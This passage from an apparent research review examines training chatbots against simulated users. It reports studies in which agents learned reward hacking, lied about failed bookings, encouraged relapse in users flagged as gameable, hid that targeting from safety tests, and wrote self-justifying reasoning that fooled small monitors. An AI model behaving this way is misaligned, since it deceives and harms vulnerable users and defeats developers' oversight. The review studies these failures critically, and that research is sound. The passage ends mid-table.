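The choice of simulator also seems to matter more as a conversation goes on. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one with the role-player with real openings. Both assistants scored about the same in long and short conversations when that role-player was the user. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, both scored lower in longer conversations, and the score of the assistant trained with the role-player fell faster. Errors that accumulate over turns, as they do in the simulation lemma, would produce this pattern.

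The score for each length comes only from conversations that lasted that long. The fine-tuned simulator usually ends a conversation when a real user would, while the role-players almost never end one. The fine-tuned simulator's long conversations may therefore involve harder requests or less satisfied users, which would lower both assistants' scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

In the human study, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow over the five turns, but the intervals for individual turns are wide. The design may have hidden part of the effect, because both assistants always answered the same history. The participant had built that history from the better replies, so neither assistant's mistakes affected its later turns for long.

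### Mostly narrow practice

Suh and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned simulator exposes the assistant to a wider range of users, and that the role-play-trained assistants adapted to quirks of their simulators. Their evidence supports the first explanation better. The role-playing simulators' follow-up messages never became more demanding, so the assistants could not practice with difficult users. Adding real openings and personas helped, as expected if the problem is a lack of variety in training. The role-play-trained assistant also kept more than half of its gain with simulators it had not trained with.

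Suh and colleagues also do not identify a trick that works only on the role-player. The role-player gave no ratings, so the assistant could not have gamed them. The bullet points are as likely to have pleased the judges, who read every draft and knew the user's goal, so they are not clear evidence of such a trick. The study shows that training with a role-player can be nearly useless to people, but it does not show that the assistant exploited the role-player.

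### A reward from the database

*LOGIGEN*, from researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University, trained customer-service agents without any judge model. Each task has a starting database and a target database, and the agent succeeds if its actions turn one into the other. Let $D_0$ be the number of rows by which the two differ at the start and $D_t$ the number that still separate the database from the target after turn $t$. Progress is then

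$$P_t=1-\frac{\min(D_t,D_0)}{D_0}$$

If the task is to add four records, adding the first one correctly raises $P_t$ from 0 to 0.25. In *LOGIGEN*'s version of GRPO, a step that lowers $P_t$ or breaks a company rule counts against the agent even if the conversation later succeeds.

The reward depends only on the database, so the agent can raise its reward only by improving at the task or by getting messages from the simulated customer that make the task easier, such as a hint a real person would not think to give.

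To test whether agents do this, *LOGIGEN* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions of the same simulated customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The versions differed only in temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. The customer answers a given question nearly the same way every time at 0.1, but its answers vary at 1.0. A phrasing that draws a helpful reply from the predictable customer will keep doing so, and training will steadily reinforce it.

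The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and reached a higher training reward, but this may only be because a consistent customer is easier to serve. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, this agent's scores stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, the agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

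The agent still did well with DeepSeek-V3.2, so it had not forgotten how to use the database and must have come to depend on something about that model's messages. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent may have found wording that elicits hints or favorable replies, which is plausible. The decline is stronger evidence of exploitation than anything in Suh and colleagues' study, where the trained assistants still scored above the untrained one with every simulator.

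Narrow practice could also explain the decline. Suppose DeepSeek-V3.2 always gives an order number when asked for "details". The agent would stop asking for the number by name and would fail with a customer who answers "what details?". It would have lost a useful habit without receiving any undeserved help. A reader cannot distinguish this from exploitation using score curves alone, and would need to check whether the late conversations contain hints that the customer's instructions do not justify.

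The experiment also involved no people. GPT-4.1 is another language model, so an agent that does badly with it might do better or worse with real customers.

The same caution applies to *LOGIGEN*'s main result, a success rate of 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, while many of the rival models in the comparison were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. *LOGIGEN* used the varied customer for its main training, which should have limited the problem, but its experiment shows why a score with the training simulator can mislead.

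### Worse at editing after training

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to edit documents and to tutor a student in mathematics. The reward for editing was BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences the final document shares with a reference text. For mathematics, a judge model checked the final answer against the correct one. One agent trained with a prompted simulator, Qwen 2.5 7B, and another with a calibrated version of the same model, fine-tuned on conversations. A third agent learned from recorded conversations only. In the tests, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user:

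| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse at editing. Its BLEU score fell by 6 points, much more than the 1 to 2 points by which repeated runs varied. Its average output also grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000.

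Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompted simulator's tendency to accept incorrect work and leak the right answer. Only leaks could have raised the editing reward directly, since the simulator's approval does not change the final document. An agent that learned to copy reference text leaked from the simulator's prompt would clearly be exploiting the simulator, and would do badly with a user who revealed less. However, they do not report how often either fault occurred, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

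The results for mathematics do not fit the explanation easily. The prompted simulator also had the correct answers in its prompt, yet the agent trained with it improved from 82.3% to 89.3% with the test user. The agent might have learned to wait for leaked answers, which could raise its score if the test user leaked them too, since that user's prompt also contained the solution. Or it might have learned to tutor. The further gain from calibration, to 91.5%, is smaller than the variation between runs.

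Qwen3-235B played the user in these tests, and no people took part. The paper describes the calibrated simulator as aligned with human behavior, but that simulator learned from conversations in which Qwen3-235B also played the user. The recorded conversations came from Qwen3-235B too. Both agents that kept their editing skill had therefore trained on messages written by the test user or an imitation of it, while the agent that lost its skill had not. The experiment shows that it helps to train with a simulator that resembles the test user, but not that the calibrated simulator resembles a person.

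The scoring also leaves some doubt. BLEU gives a low score to a good edit that uses different words from the reference. In mathematics, Qwen3-235B was both the simulated user and the judge, although comparing an answer with a known solution requires little subjective judgment.

In one pair of sample conversations, the untrained agent fails after 14 messages to find where a function with nested square roots is defined, while the trained agent succeeds within 7. Some of this difference may have come from the user rather than the agent, because the untrained agent's user began by mentioning only "nested roots", whereas the trained agent's user gave the whole formula in the first message.

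### Evidence that role-play training helps people

The strongest evidence that role-playing simulators may be useful comes from CollabLLM, the project that supplied Suh and colleagues' prompt. Its developers, Wu, Galley and colleagues, reported in 2025 that an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator did better with people. Suh and colleagues found no gain. They also took their judges' instructions and the design of their human study from CollabLLM, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

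Differences in training may explain why the two projects' results differ. They started from different assistants. CollabLLM also scores a reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation, whereas Suh and colleagues gave every reply in a conversation the same reward. The version of CollabLLM that Wang and colleagues reproduced learns from a fixed set of conversations, so the agent cannot keep adjusting to the simulator during training and has less opportunity to pick up habits that suit only the simulator. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

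Wang and colleagues' version of CollabLLM hardly improved on the untrained model. It scored 33.1 in editing, up from 32.2, and stayed at 82.3% in mathematics. This is weak evidence against CollabLLM's result, because Wang and colleagues used a different starting model and tested with a simulated user, Qwen3-235B, whereas CollabLLM succeeded with people.

In a second reported success with people, agents trained in UserRL's simulated environments outperformed proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed this, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). However, a comparison with other models doesn't show whether the simulated user improved the agents. UserRL's agents also learned from examples before reinforcement learning began, which could account for part of their advantage.

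A gain with people also doesn't rule out exploitation. An assistant could learn to ask better questions, which helps with both people and the simulator, and also learn a phrase that makes the simulator, but not people, more forthcoming. Its average result with people would still rise because of the better questions. People may also prefer the trained assistant because it exploits a weakness they share with the simulator.

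Suh and colleagues' results also partly support role-playing simulators. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, and real openings and personas raised this to 59.9% and 61.3%. However, the writers in the human study saw no benefit from the basic version.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. On WildBench, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics and coding between assistants trained with the basic role-player and those trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but the difference was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. Wang and colleagues' prompted simulator also caused harm in editing rather than mathematics. A misleading user does more harm in editing because the editor has to keep learning from the user what the text should become, whereas a tutor can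 solve a mathematics problem once the student has stated it.

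## Manipulation learned from simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In the training experiments so far, the simulated user wrote messages while something else, such as a judge model or a database, supplied the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had the simulated user supply the reward as well, to see what could happen if a company trained a chatbot to earn its users' approval. Companies have good reasons to do this, since user ratings are free and satisfied users come back. The agent learned to encourage addictions and to lie about failed bookings. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the agent learned to give it to those users and behave well with everyone else.

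### Turning ratings into training

GRPO compares several replies to the same message, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. Williams and colleagues applied it in repeated cycles:

1. The agent talks to a new batch of simulated users, 160 per environment.
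2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.2. A conversation with two replies gets the average of their scores.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, which makes ten of each in a batch of 160. The rest play no part in the update.
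4. KTO makes the agent's replies in the thumbs-up group more probable and those in the thumbs-down group less probable.
5. The updated agent talks to new users, and the cycle repeats until the average rating stops rising.

In step 4, KTO compares the agent $\pi$ with a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a reply $y$ to a history $x$, it raises the value

$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down}\end{cases}\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

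Here $r$ measures how much more probable the reply has become, and $z$ estimates how far the agent as a whole has moved from the reference copy. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how soon it levels off. A reply that has already become much more probable therefore has little further effect.

Williams and colleagues did not ask the simulated users directly for a thumbs-up, because language models were very bad at keeping thumbs-ups rare. Each user in their method sees a single reply, so the label depends on the user as well as the reply, as it would in real thumbs data. An easily pleased user can give a mediocre reply a thumbs-up.

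The agent was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training. The same model rated the replies and wrote the users' later messages. In one setting Llama was not realistic enough, so GPT-4o mini did the rating instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations so that the agent was never given the same one twice.

### Four settings

| Setting | Simulated user | What the agent learned to do |
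|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage the user |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Announce a successful booking, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
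| Politics | Asks a question that gives away an ideology | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a chef with a past heroin addiction was nervous about a food critic's visit and considered using heroin again. The trained agent called this a great idea. In a booking conversation, the agent told a couple that their anniversary table was reserved even though the restaurant's system was down. In the advice setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential medicine would probably make little difference. The simulated patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful.

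Before training, the agent did almost none of this, apart from some bad advice in the third setting. Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles and then became more extreme, even though KTO only picks out the best and worst of what the agent happens to write and does not search for harmful replies. A slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly better rating and becomes the starting point for the next cycle. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and with a simpler method that only imitated the best conversations.

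The lie about the booking exploits a vulnerability that nearly everyone shares. A customer who cannot see the error message will be pleased, at least until they arrive at the restaurant, so a perfect imitation of a customer would reward the lie too. Encouragement and political agreement would work on only some people. The advice setting is closer to simulator exploitation. In it, users who choose a harmful action, such as taking up gambling or skipping their medicine, have a good experience and then rate the agent highly. Real people don't reliably enjoy these choices, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic.

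### When only 2% of users reward harm

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two kinds. Gameable users, from whom an agent can get positive feedback by harmful means, gave high ratings for encouragement. The others gave high ratings for being told to stop. Each conversation began with a memory note about the user, like those some chatbots keep, which described gameable users as easily swayed by the chatbot and the others as independent.

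Even when only 2% of simulated users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others sound advice. Williams and colleagues showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions sent the same message and differed only in two character traits. The agent offered to help the independent version find the causes of his anger, but told the gameable version to shout more often.

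A short calculation shows why this pays. Let $p$ be the share of gameable users, and suppose they rate a manipulative reply $g$ points higher than an honest one. Everyone else rates it $c$ points lower. An agent that recognizes gameable users can manipulate them and stay honest with the rest, which changes its average rating by

$$pg+(1-p)\times 0=pg$$

This is above zero however small $p$ is. An agent that cannot tell users apart has to manipulate everyone or no one. Manipulating everyone changes the average by $pg-(1-p)c$, so it pays only if

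$$pg>(1-p)\,c$$

With $p=0.02$, manipulating everyone would raise the average rating only if the bonus $g$ were more than $0.98/0.02=49$ times the loss $c$. If both are 6 points on the ten-point scale, manipulating only the gameable users raises the average by 0.12 points, while manipulating everyone lowers it by 5.76.

Even a gain as small as 0.12 can influence training, because KTO learns from individual conversations and not from the average. Gameable users make up 2% of users but probably a larger share of the conversations that KTO selects, because they rate honest advice very low and encouragement very high.

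In practice, an agent will recognize some gameable users and miss others. Suppose it manipulates a fraction $h$ of gameable users and, by mistake, a fraction $f$ of the rest. This pays if

$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,g}$$

This can be applied to an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which half of the users were gameable. All the opening messages were alike, so the agent could learn about a user only from their second message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others, a ratio of 3.75. If the bonus $g$ equals the loss $c$, targeting this inaccurate produces a net gain only when more than about 21% of users are gameable. At 2%, the bonus would have to be 13 times the loss. The result for 2% of users therefore depends on a clear signal, which the memory note supplied. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and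 colleagues (2025) also say that targeting depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

The signal that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In another test where half the users were gameable, the notes said that the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with users described as gullible. When there were no notes and the users' opening messages differed only subtly, the agent had trouble telling users apart in one turn but could do it in two.

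Targeting gameable users also makes the harm hard to find. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations can expect to see two with such users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They first added examples from two public collections of safe and unsafe replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, to every training cycle. This reduced the harm in the therapy setting only slightly, even when the added examples made up 75% of the data. The calculation above suggests a reason. The added examples probably contain nothing like the memory notes, so an agent can learn to refuse the dangerous requests in the collections and still encourage a user whose note marks them as gameable.

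In the second, GPT-4o mini read each conversation and vetoed the harmful ones before they could be used for training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- A short prompt asked whether the agent's replies were harmful.
- A longer prompt listed principles, such as honesty and respect for privacy, and asked the same question.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and anything above 2 was out.
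- The judge used the short prompt, but vetoed conversations became thumbs-down examples instead of disappearing.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the advantages of two versions did not seem to help further.

In the booking setting, the filter changed the kind of harm. One user was considering a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the original Llama model mentioned a technical problem. After ordinary training, the agent invented dates and a price and offered to book. After training with the filter, it didn't mention the error, but agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a ticket.

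With a filter of this kind, training selects the highest-rated conversations only from those the judge lets through. Admitting the error displeases the user and lying about the booking fails the check, but the agent can avoid both problems by talking the user out of the booking. Williams and colleagues point out that a customer would probably discover a false booking eventually, whereas this gentler discouragement is harder to detect.

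The manipulation was also hard for the judge to detect, even though the judge saw the error message and its prompt explained that the user could not see it and that hiding errors was deceptive. Many of the booking and advice conversations that the judge let through were still harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the agent still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. A better judge might have caught the harmful booking and advice conversations, but the borderline ones would need a stricter threshold or some other check on whether small steps add up to harmful behavior.

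### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained agents three standard tests. The first measures how much an agent's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third gives the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three:

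| Agent | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

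The tests detected a problem when every user in the therapy or politics setting was gameable, but not in the agent that targeted 2% of users or the one that lied about bookings. The agent trained with safety data still encouraged harm in the therapy setting, yet it scored better on all three tests than the model had before training, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

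The general tests probably missed the harmful habits because none of them involves a person with a problem and a note about their character. It is less likely that the habits were too narrow to detect, since they carried over to problems of the same type that the agent had not met in training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the agent trained to give advice on actions also lied consistently about bookings.

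A language model that read the agent's conversations in the therapy and politics settings could identify the overt harm in them. This check requires conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

### Reasoning that defends the reward

A developer might hope to catch manipulation by reading the agent's reasoning. Williams and colleagues took an agent trained in the therapy setting with 10% of users gameable and told it to write a private plan before each reply, which it had never done in training. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. When his note described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the agent argued in its plan that the drug would protect his job. When the note described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the agent addressed the dangers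 of a relapse instead.

In its plans, the agent almost always claimed to be acting for the user's good, even when it also proposed to manipulate the user. Reasoning almost never led the agent to a safer reply. In an extreme test, the note stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The agent advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts, the only case Williams and colleagues saw in which planning changed the agent's decision. They call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

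This part of the study gives examples, not a measurement. In the prompt, Williams and colleagues repeatedly pressed the agent to explain its motives, which may have encouraged it to invent some. They acknowledge that a written plan may also not reflect what determined the reply.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the effect more systematically with the same base model and almost the same training method. For each prompt, the agent wrote 16 answers with its reasoning, and the best and worst became the good and bad examples for KTO. One agent learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to favor risky or safe choices, or immediate or delayed payments. Howe and Carroll then gave each agent written principles opposed to what it had learned. Over the course of training, the agents followed the principles less and increasingly distorted their reasoning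 to justify this, as rated by a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One of the researchers rated 50 of the answers on the judge's five-point scale and came within a point of its score on 46.

The distorted reasoning also misled a small monitor, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly flagged an answer as breaking the principles when shown only the answer, but approved it when also shown the reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases. A capable monitor can therefore avoid being misled by this small model's reasoning, but Howe and Carroll note that companies usually use monitors much smaller than the models being checked, to save time and money.

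### Users designed to be gameable

The main objection to the experiment is that the agents learned to exploit a weakness that Williams and colleagues had written into the prompts. In the therapy setting, the prompt for rating replies described a gameable user with a spending problem who would like the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". The booking prompt described a user who doesn't like errors, and the booking tool failed every time. The politics prompt described a user who prefers replies that fit their ideology. No real users took part, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such replies, or how consistently.

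The word "manipulation" is also open to doubt. According to a footnote in the conference version, the gameable users were not gullible in how they rated replies, because they consistently rewarded support for what they already leaned towards. In the therapy setting, then, the agent earned good ratings by telling users what they wanted to hear, which greatly harmed them, rather than by tricking them. "Deception" better describes the booking setting, and the advice setting comes closest to manipulation because there the agent changed what undecided users did.

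Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it would. They argue that the simulated feedback need only be realistic for a small minority of users, since the agent will find that minority. Some people would give such feedback, they say, because people like to have their views confirmed, rate a reply before they see its consequences, and cannot see everything the agent does, and because a few want to teach it bad behavior. Testing the agents on real people with addictions would also have been costly and perhaps unethical.

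The argument from a small minority is good but incomplete. It requires a signal that identifies the minority and enough consistent feedback from them. A real person with a gambling problem may thank the agent one day and resent it the next, which lowers $g$. Simulated users are probably also too forgiving in general. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas real users were less so. These doubts apply less to the booking result, which doesn't depend on an unusual user and requires only that people prefer good news to bad and can't check it at once.

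### People who judged the answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a related effect occurs with people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. As in most training of this kind, an automatic stand-in for human judgment supplied the reward. People then judged the models' work before and after training. For the passages, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correctness barely improved, but approval rose:

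| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passages, model of preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two very simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

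The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's checks.

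Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', but most made more mistakes judging it, so carelessness does not explain the result. The flawed reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

This is good evidence that people share the simulated evaluators' vulnerability, because the models trained against the simulations and then misled people who had no part in the training. It also shows that imitating people closely does not prevent the problem. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues watched how people checked code and built a reward that imitated them. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as closely as people's correlated with one another's (0.63). But the reward also copied people's habit of writing easy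 tests, so the model learned to pass those.

The study doesn't cover the worst behavior in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The evaluators were judging short pieces of work under time pressure, had no personal stake in the answers, and earned more for being right. The model also had no information about who would judge it, so it could not target anyone. Williams and colleagues conclude that ordinary users should be easier to exploit than these evaluators. That is plausible, since users reveal a lot about themselves, but they also live with the consequences of bad advice and may care more about getting the right answer.

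### Real users' hearts and thumbs

Companies have since reported the results of training on feedback from their own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart emoji, or Love reaction, from users. They used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The predictor is a kind of simulated user that only gives feedback, but unlike Llama in the therapy setting, it had learned from real reactions.

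Han and colleagues then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot. The version with a small weight on predicted hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with three times that weight received 28% more, so what the agent learned from the predictor carried over to people. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. However, scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the predictor sometimes penalized justified refusals because people rarely reward a refusal with a heart. With too much weight on hearts, the agent also began to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the reaction to close a conversation warmly, so the agent had learned to get hearts by saying goodbye rather than by giving better responses.

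None of this amounts to manipulation of vulnerable people, and Han and colleagues did not report checking whether the model targeted them. Their figures suggest that scarce data would be one practical obstacle to such targeting, since only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. If 2% of those hearts came from gameable users, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from such users, although a company with hundreds of millions of messages would still collect thousands.

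A more serious case occurred on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

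The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Focusing on short-term feedback is one of the four weaknesses that Williams and colleagues had listed about five months earlier.

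The problem also escaped notice, much as their experiment would suggest. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

The episode is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. It did report that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, which is similar to the role of the notes in the therapy setting, but it did not describe a model that behaved well with most users and harmfully with a few. Because the ratings came from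 people, the episode shows that real feedback can push a model in this direction, but it does not show that simulated feedback would do so to the same degree.

Williams and colleagues also point to two older and more disturbing cases, in which chatbots appeared to encourage a man who wanted to kill the British queen and another who died by suicide. Both happened on platforms publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. This is at most a hint that the training caused the replies. Nobody has shown that it did, and because such platforms offer companionship, they may attract more people in distress.

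### Newer models

The agents in the original experiment were models from 2024, and Howe and Carroll reused one of them. Later work has extended the idea more than repeated it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, a 2026 paper, a model trains continuously on feedback from users played by Qwen3 8B. Unlike gameable users, these users briefly praise a quality the answer really has, such as clarity, and accept refusals without complaint. The paper's title states its conclusion, that a model can gradually become misaligned even when the feedback is benign. This is a different claim from the one Williams and colleagues made, but if it is true, removing gameable users from the simulation would not be enough to make such training safe.

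It is hard to predict how a current model would do in the original four settings. KTO can only reinforce replies that the agent already writes occasionally. If a harmful reply appears once in 100 conversations, a batch of 160 conversations has an 80% chance of containing one. If better safety training makes such replies ten times rarer, the chance falls to 15%. That would slow the first step, but training could still reach the same behavior over many cycles, through a series of milder replies. A more capable model would also be better at inferring from a few messages what kind of person it is talking to, which is the ability that lets targeting earn reward.

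Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when conversations ran for up to ten turns instead of one or two, although longer conversations give the agent more time to influence the user. They attribute this result to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make manipulation more effective.

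## Agents rewarded for moving a simulated person's feelings, beliefs or choices

Agents that comfort people, argue with them or sell to them aim to change what people feel, believe or choose. A thumbs-up records only whether a user liked a reply, so several research groups instead reward the agent based on the feelings, beliefs or choices a simulated person reports, or on how much these changed. The agent then gains from anything that improves the report, including false claims and tactics that would not work on a real person.

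### A score for the user's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to comfort people. The simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V3, has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply it reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes its next message. The reward for the conversation is the final score $e_T$, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

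$$r=\frac{e_T}{100}$$

On a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, the best agent's average final score rose from 13.3 before training to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so these figures mainly show how well the agent learned to satisfy users simulated by that model.

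Wang, Ma and colleagues call the scores "verifiable" and argue that they avoid reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without the intended skill. They note that the simulated user follows set steps and gives reasons for each score, whereas a learned reward model produces only a number. They also used a wide range of personas and intentions to keep the agent from exploiting a single preference. They found that higher scores were not simply the result of longer replies.

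None of this rules out exploitation. A program can't verify the scores, because they are a language model's reports of how a fictional person feels and there is no fact to check them against. Following set steps makes the scores more consistent, but *LOGIGEN*'s experiment with a predictable customer suggests that consistency can make a flaw easier for an agent to learn. Personas that all come from one model may share its biases, and agents may find shortcuts other than length.

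An earlier project, which designed the simulated user, provides better support. The simulated user's emotion scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. However, a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold after training that pushes the score up. Bakshi and Bose's robot scorer similarly lost its accuracy during a search for high-scoring plans.

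With training, praise became much more common and a category called deep empathy grew more than eightfold in the best agent, while advice stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy, but training with a simulated user that merely responded well to compliments and agreement would have produced much the same change. The deep-empathy category includes telling the user a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to invent. Agents trained without a planning step before each reply tended towards stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", but still scored 61.7 or more.

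Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a more demanding user, which revealed less about its feelings and accepted 33.1% of the agent's strategies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary user. The best agent's score fell to 59.6 with this user, although part of the drop must come from the user being harder to please. An agent trained with the demanding user did worse, scoring 66.4 with the ordinary user and 44.7 with the demanding one. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak agent too little feedback to learn from.

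### A shift in agreement

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained 3-billion-parameter models to argue for a claim $Q$, such as that a country should abolish an office. The simulated listener, Qwen 2.5 7B, rates its agreement with the claim, $s(Q)$, from 0 to 4, and also rates the opposite claim, $\neg Q$. Language models sometimes agree with both, so Han, Liu and You combine the two ratings:

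$$S=0.5+\frac{s(Q)-s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

If the score is $S$ before the agent's turn and $S'$ after the listener's reply, the main reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S'-S}{1-S} & \text{if } S'\ge S\\[2mm] \dfrac{S'-S}{S} & \text{if } S'<S\end{cases}$$

Moving a listener from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a third of a point, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 earns a full point. Han, Liu and You reason that the last step to full agreement is the hardest. The formula therefore gives the agent a large reward for pressing someone who already mostly agrees.

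They compared plain reinforcement learning with their own method, also called ToMAP. In it, the agent first lists three likely objections, and a small classifier estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. The table gives the average shift in agreement over three collections of topics, in percentage points. Only the first listener took part in training:

| Persuader | Qwen 2.5 7B as listener | Llama 3.1 8B as listener | Phi-4 as listener |
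|---|---|---|---|
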